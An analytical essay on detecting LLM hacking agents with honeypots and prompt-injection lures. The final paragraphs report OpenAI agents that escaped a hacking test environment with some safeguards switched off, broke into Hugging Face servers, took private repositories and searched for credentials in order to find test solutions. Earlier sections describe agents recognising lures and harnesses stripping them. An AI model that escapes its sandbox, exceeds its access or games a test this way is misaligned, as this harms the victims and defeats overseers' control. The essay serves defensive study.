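The honeypot can flag an LLM agent only if the agent logs in and receives a lure, and its model reads the lure and follows it. Sensitivity is the product of the success rates at these four steps. If each step succeeded half the time, sensitivity would be 0.5⁴, or about 0.06, close to the lower value in the table.

An attack can fail in its first steps, before a model is involved. An attacker might use an ordinary script to guess passwords and start the model only on machines that look promising. The script's failed guesses would add to the total number of interactions, but no lure would reach a model.

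Even if an agent logs in, its model may not receive the full text. The harness, which is the software that connects a model to its tools and controls how it runs, could remove a lure by shortening or summarizing the text. Pasquini and colleagues found that harnesses cut long command output at different points, and that some give the model a summary written by another model.

An agent may also recognise the decoy and leave. Pasquini and colleagues cite tests of Rouxii, an AI system for penetration testing. It correctly identified open-source honeypots in 97 percent of cases when its instructions included clues to look for, and in 19 percent when they did not.

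Agents are less certain to obey injected instructions than they were in 2024, because developers now train models to resist them. The five newer models that Pasquini and colleagues tested never gave their real names, but over the 30 runs they contacted the address in the injected text 27 times, sending empty messages, placeholders or a false name that the text had supplied. A lure that asks only for a meaningless string, as Palisade's banner does, might still catch some of these models.

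However, when Pasquini and colleagues checked 21 of the runs for signs of suspicion, they found that the agent had called the text a prompt injection during the attack in all of them. In 12, it went on to call the machine a honeypot or trap. The agents continued attacking but told their operator, who could then avoid the server. If sensitivity has fallen in this way since 2024, the number of agents could have grown even if the count of flagged visitors stayed flat.

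These losses affect agents that reach Palisade's servers, but other agents may never try to connect. Reworr and Volkov acknowledge that their 10 addresses receive only a small share of global attack traffic, and that more sophisticated attackers may choose better-protected targets. Scripts already guess weak SSH passwords cheaply, so an attacker has little reason to pay for a language model to do it. An agent is more useful when choosing the next step takes some judgement. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest imitating industrial control systems or military networks to attract more sophisticated agents. Reworr and Volkov planned to extend the honeypot to websites, databases, email services and industrial control systems.

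By design, the counts also exclude AI-assisted hacking. If an attacker uses a model to find a software flaw or write malware, then attacks with an ordinary script, the attack looks like any other bot's.

### Traps that do not rely on injection

The traps that Reworr helped develop for *Say Shibboleth*, published in November 2026, do not rely on an agent's obedience. Pasquini and colleagues require the attacker to reveal identifying information to get something it wants. They also try to identify the model and harness behind an attack, which the original honeypot could not do.

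One of their traps imitates a server that uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools. The server appears to hold credentials for a set of electrical substations. To connect, a visitor has to enter the name of the model it is running in what looks like a normal technical field. The server then requires short pieces of writing, such as a log entry, before it releases the fake credentials.

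The researchers use the stated name if it is valid and not on a list of names that models often give falsely. Otherwise they compare the writing with samples from known models, since models differ in their wording and the details they include. When they ran this trap alongside the injection test, it obtained the model's real name in 14 of 15 runs, while the injected text never did.

The combined method identified the correct model out of 15 90 to 92 percent of the time on two traps, compared with about 7 percent for random guessing. Most of the accuracy came from the stated names, which alone identified 84 to 90 percent of models across three traps. Writing alone identified 36 to 54 percent.

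In a separate experiment, the researchers identified, in 92 percent of runs, which of four harnesses was running the agent. They relied on technical behavior, such as how long a harness waits for a slow reply.

The stated name is easy to fake. When the researchers told six models to give a false one, the accuracy of the name-based method fell from 95 to 8 percent. Identifying the models by their writing was still correct in 77 percent of those runs.

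These percentages cannot replace the missing error rates for Palisade's honeypot, because every visitor in the experiments was an AI agent. The researchers measured how well they could tell one agent from another, but did not test the traps on people or scripted bots. A trap that distinguishes models well could still misclassify a script as an agent.

Pasquini and colleagues have also put traps on the internet in a small trial, which has recorded real attack attempts. In one attempt, the visitor identified itself as DeepSeek-V4.1 running in DeepSeek's own harness, a combination the researchers had not tested. They describe such findings as sparse so far.

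### The adoption curve

Reworr also used the low rate of flags to place AI hacking on the technology adoption curve. This curve groups a technology's eventual adopters by how early they adopt it, and the first 2.5 percent are called innovators. LLM agents made far less than 2.5 percent of the recorded attacks each month, so Reworr concluded that AI hacking was still in the innovator stage.

The 2.5 percent threshold applies to adopters, whereas the honeypot counts attempts, and the two percentages can be very different. Suppose ten of 100 attackers use LLM agents and make five attempts each, while the other 90 run scripts and make 100,000 attempts each. Ten percent of the attackers have adopted agents, but agents account for only 50 of about nine million attempts, or 5.6 per million.

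Palisade's traffic is similarly uneven: one address made more than 150,000 attempts. Counting addresses instead of attempts would give a better estimate of the number of attackers, but the dashboard lists only the ten busiest addresses and the seven flagged ones, so a reader cannot work out what share used agents. Even that share would not show where attackers are on the adoption curve, because nobody knows how many will eventually adopt the technology.

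Mittelsteadt and colleagues accepted the broader conclusion in May 2026, writing that autonomous hacking agents exist but are "not yet a significant force in real-world cyber operations". Reworr had used almost the same words in early 2025. Both judgements rest on Palisade's data, so the later one does not independently confirm the earlier one.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues add that most of the traffic was probably opportunistic scanning of low-value targets, and that Palisade's techniques are new and have been tested only at limited scale. With those caveats, the counts support a claim about mass SSH scanning, which is a much narrower category than "real-world cyber operations." The wider category includes the Claude Code campaign Anthropic detected in September 2025.

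### Evidence from other channels

Mario Candela's web honeypot is the closest comparison to Palisade's. Candela used Beelzebub, an open-source honeypot program, to set up a website with fake credentials and prompt injections hidden in its pages. According to a summary of his article, he recorded 58 requests in 19 minutes from one exit node of Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The visitor switched between several tools, extracted the fake credentials from comments in the page's code, and changed strategy partway through. Candela concluded that the visitor was an LLM agent.

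That conclusion rests on the visitor's behaviour, and the summary mentions no response to the planted instructions. This approach could detect an agent that ignores every lure, which Palisade's method cannot, but it also makes it easier to mistake a person for an agent. The visitor averaged about three requests a minute, which a person could manage, and human penetration testers also switch tools and change plans. Many people share a Tor exit node, so some of the apparent switching could have come from different visitors.

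Anthropic had much better evidence about the group behind the Claude Code campaign, which it calls GTG-1002. It saw the campaign from the attackers' side, so it could identify the targets, estimate the AI agents' share of the work, and observe that the agents kept separate records for each target while attacking several at once. An SSH honeypot could not have shown any of this because it records only what happens on its own machine.

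The attackers also had specific targets in technology, finance, government and critical infrastructure, so they had no reason to visit a random server with a weak password. Palisade's confirmed count was three in both August and December 2025. A major AI-run campaign can happen without affecting the honeypot's results.

Model providers also have a limited view of attacks. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect attackers to split their work among several companies' models, so that no provider sees the whole operation. When attackers run open models themselves, investigators may have to rely on the attackers' mistakes. Pasquini and colleagues describe a campaign in which the attacker accidentally exposed session logs and configuration files. Unit 42, the threat intelligence team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, used them to identify the attacker's model as DeepSeek and its harness as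 Hermes Agent.

The intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is unusual because both the victim and the developer of the attacking agents published accounts. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, dated 16 July 2026, reported that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of the company's production infrastructure. The company's AI-based monitoring had linked several suspicious signals, and it then used other AI agents to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. It still did not know which model was responsible, or whether the attacker had bypassed the safeguards on a commercial model or used an open one.

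The agents were OpenAI's. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that many agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, with some safeguards switched off, when they escaped their isolated test environment and reached the internet. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had not intended to release, and the rest from GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents suspected that Hugging Face might host solutions to the test. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, and they downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

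No criminal or government had ordered the attack. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's later technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously while it mapped what it could do. The operator of a decoy server could not have learned from the agent's commands that it wanted to pass a test. The operator could not have identified OpenAI from the IP address either, because the agents worked through a changing set of short-lived machines and public services.

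These agents would probably never have connected to Palisade's servers. They entered through a malicious dataset that Hugging Face's systems processed, rather than through an SSH login, and they chose the company for what they expected to find there. But they also searched the internet for exposed passwords and access tokens, and one agent found 14 sets of Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset. A fake credential planted in a dataset like that would have been much more likely to detect them than a decoy SSH server.
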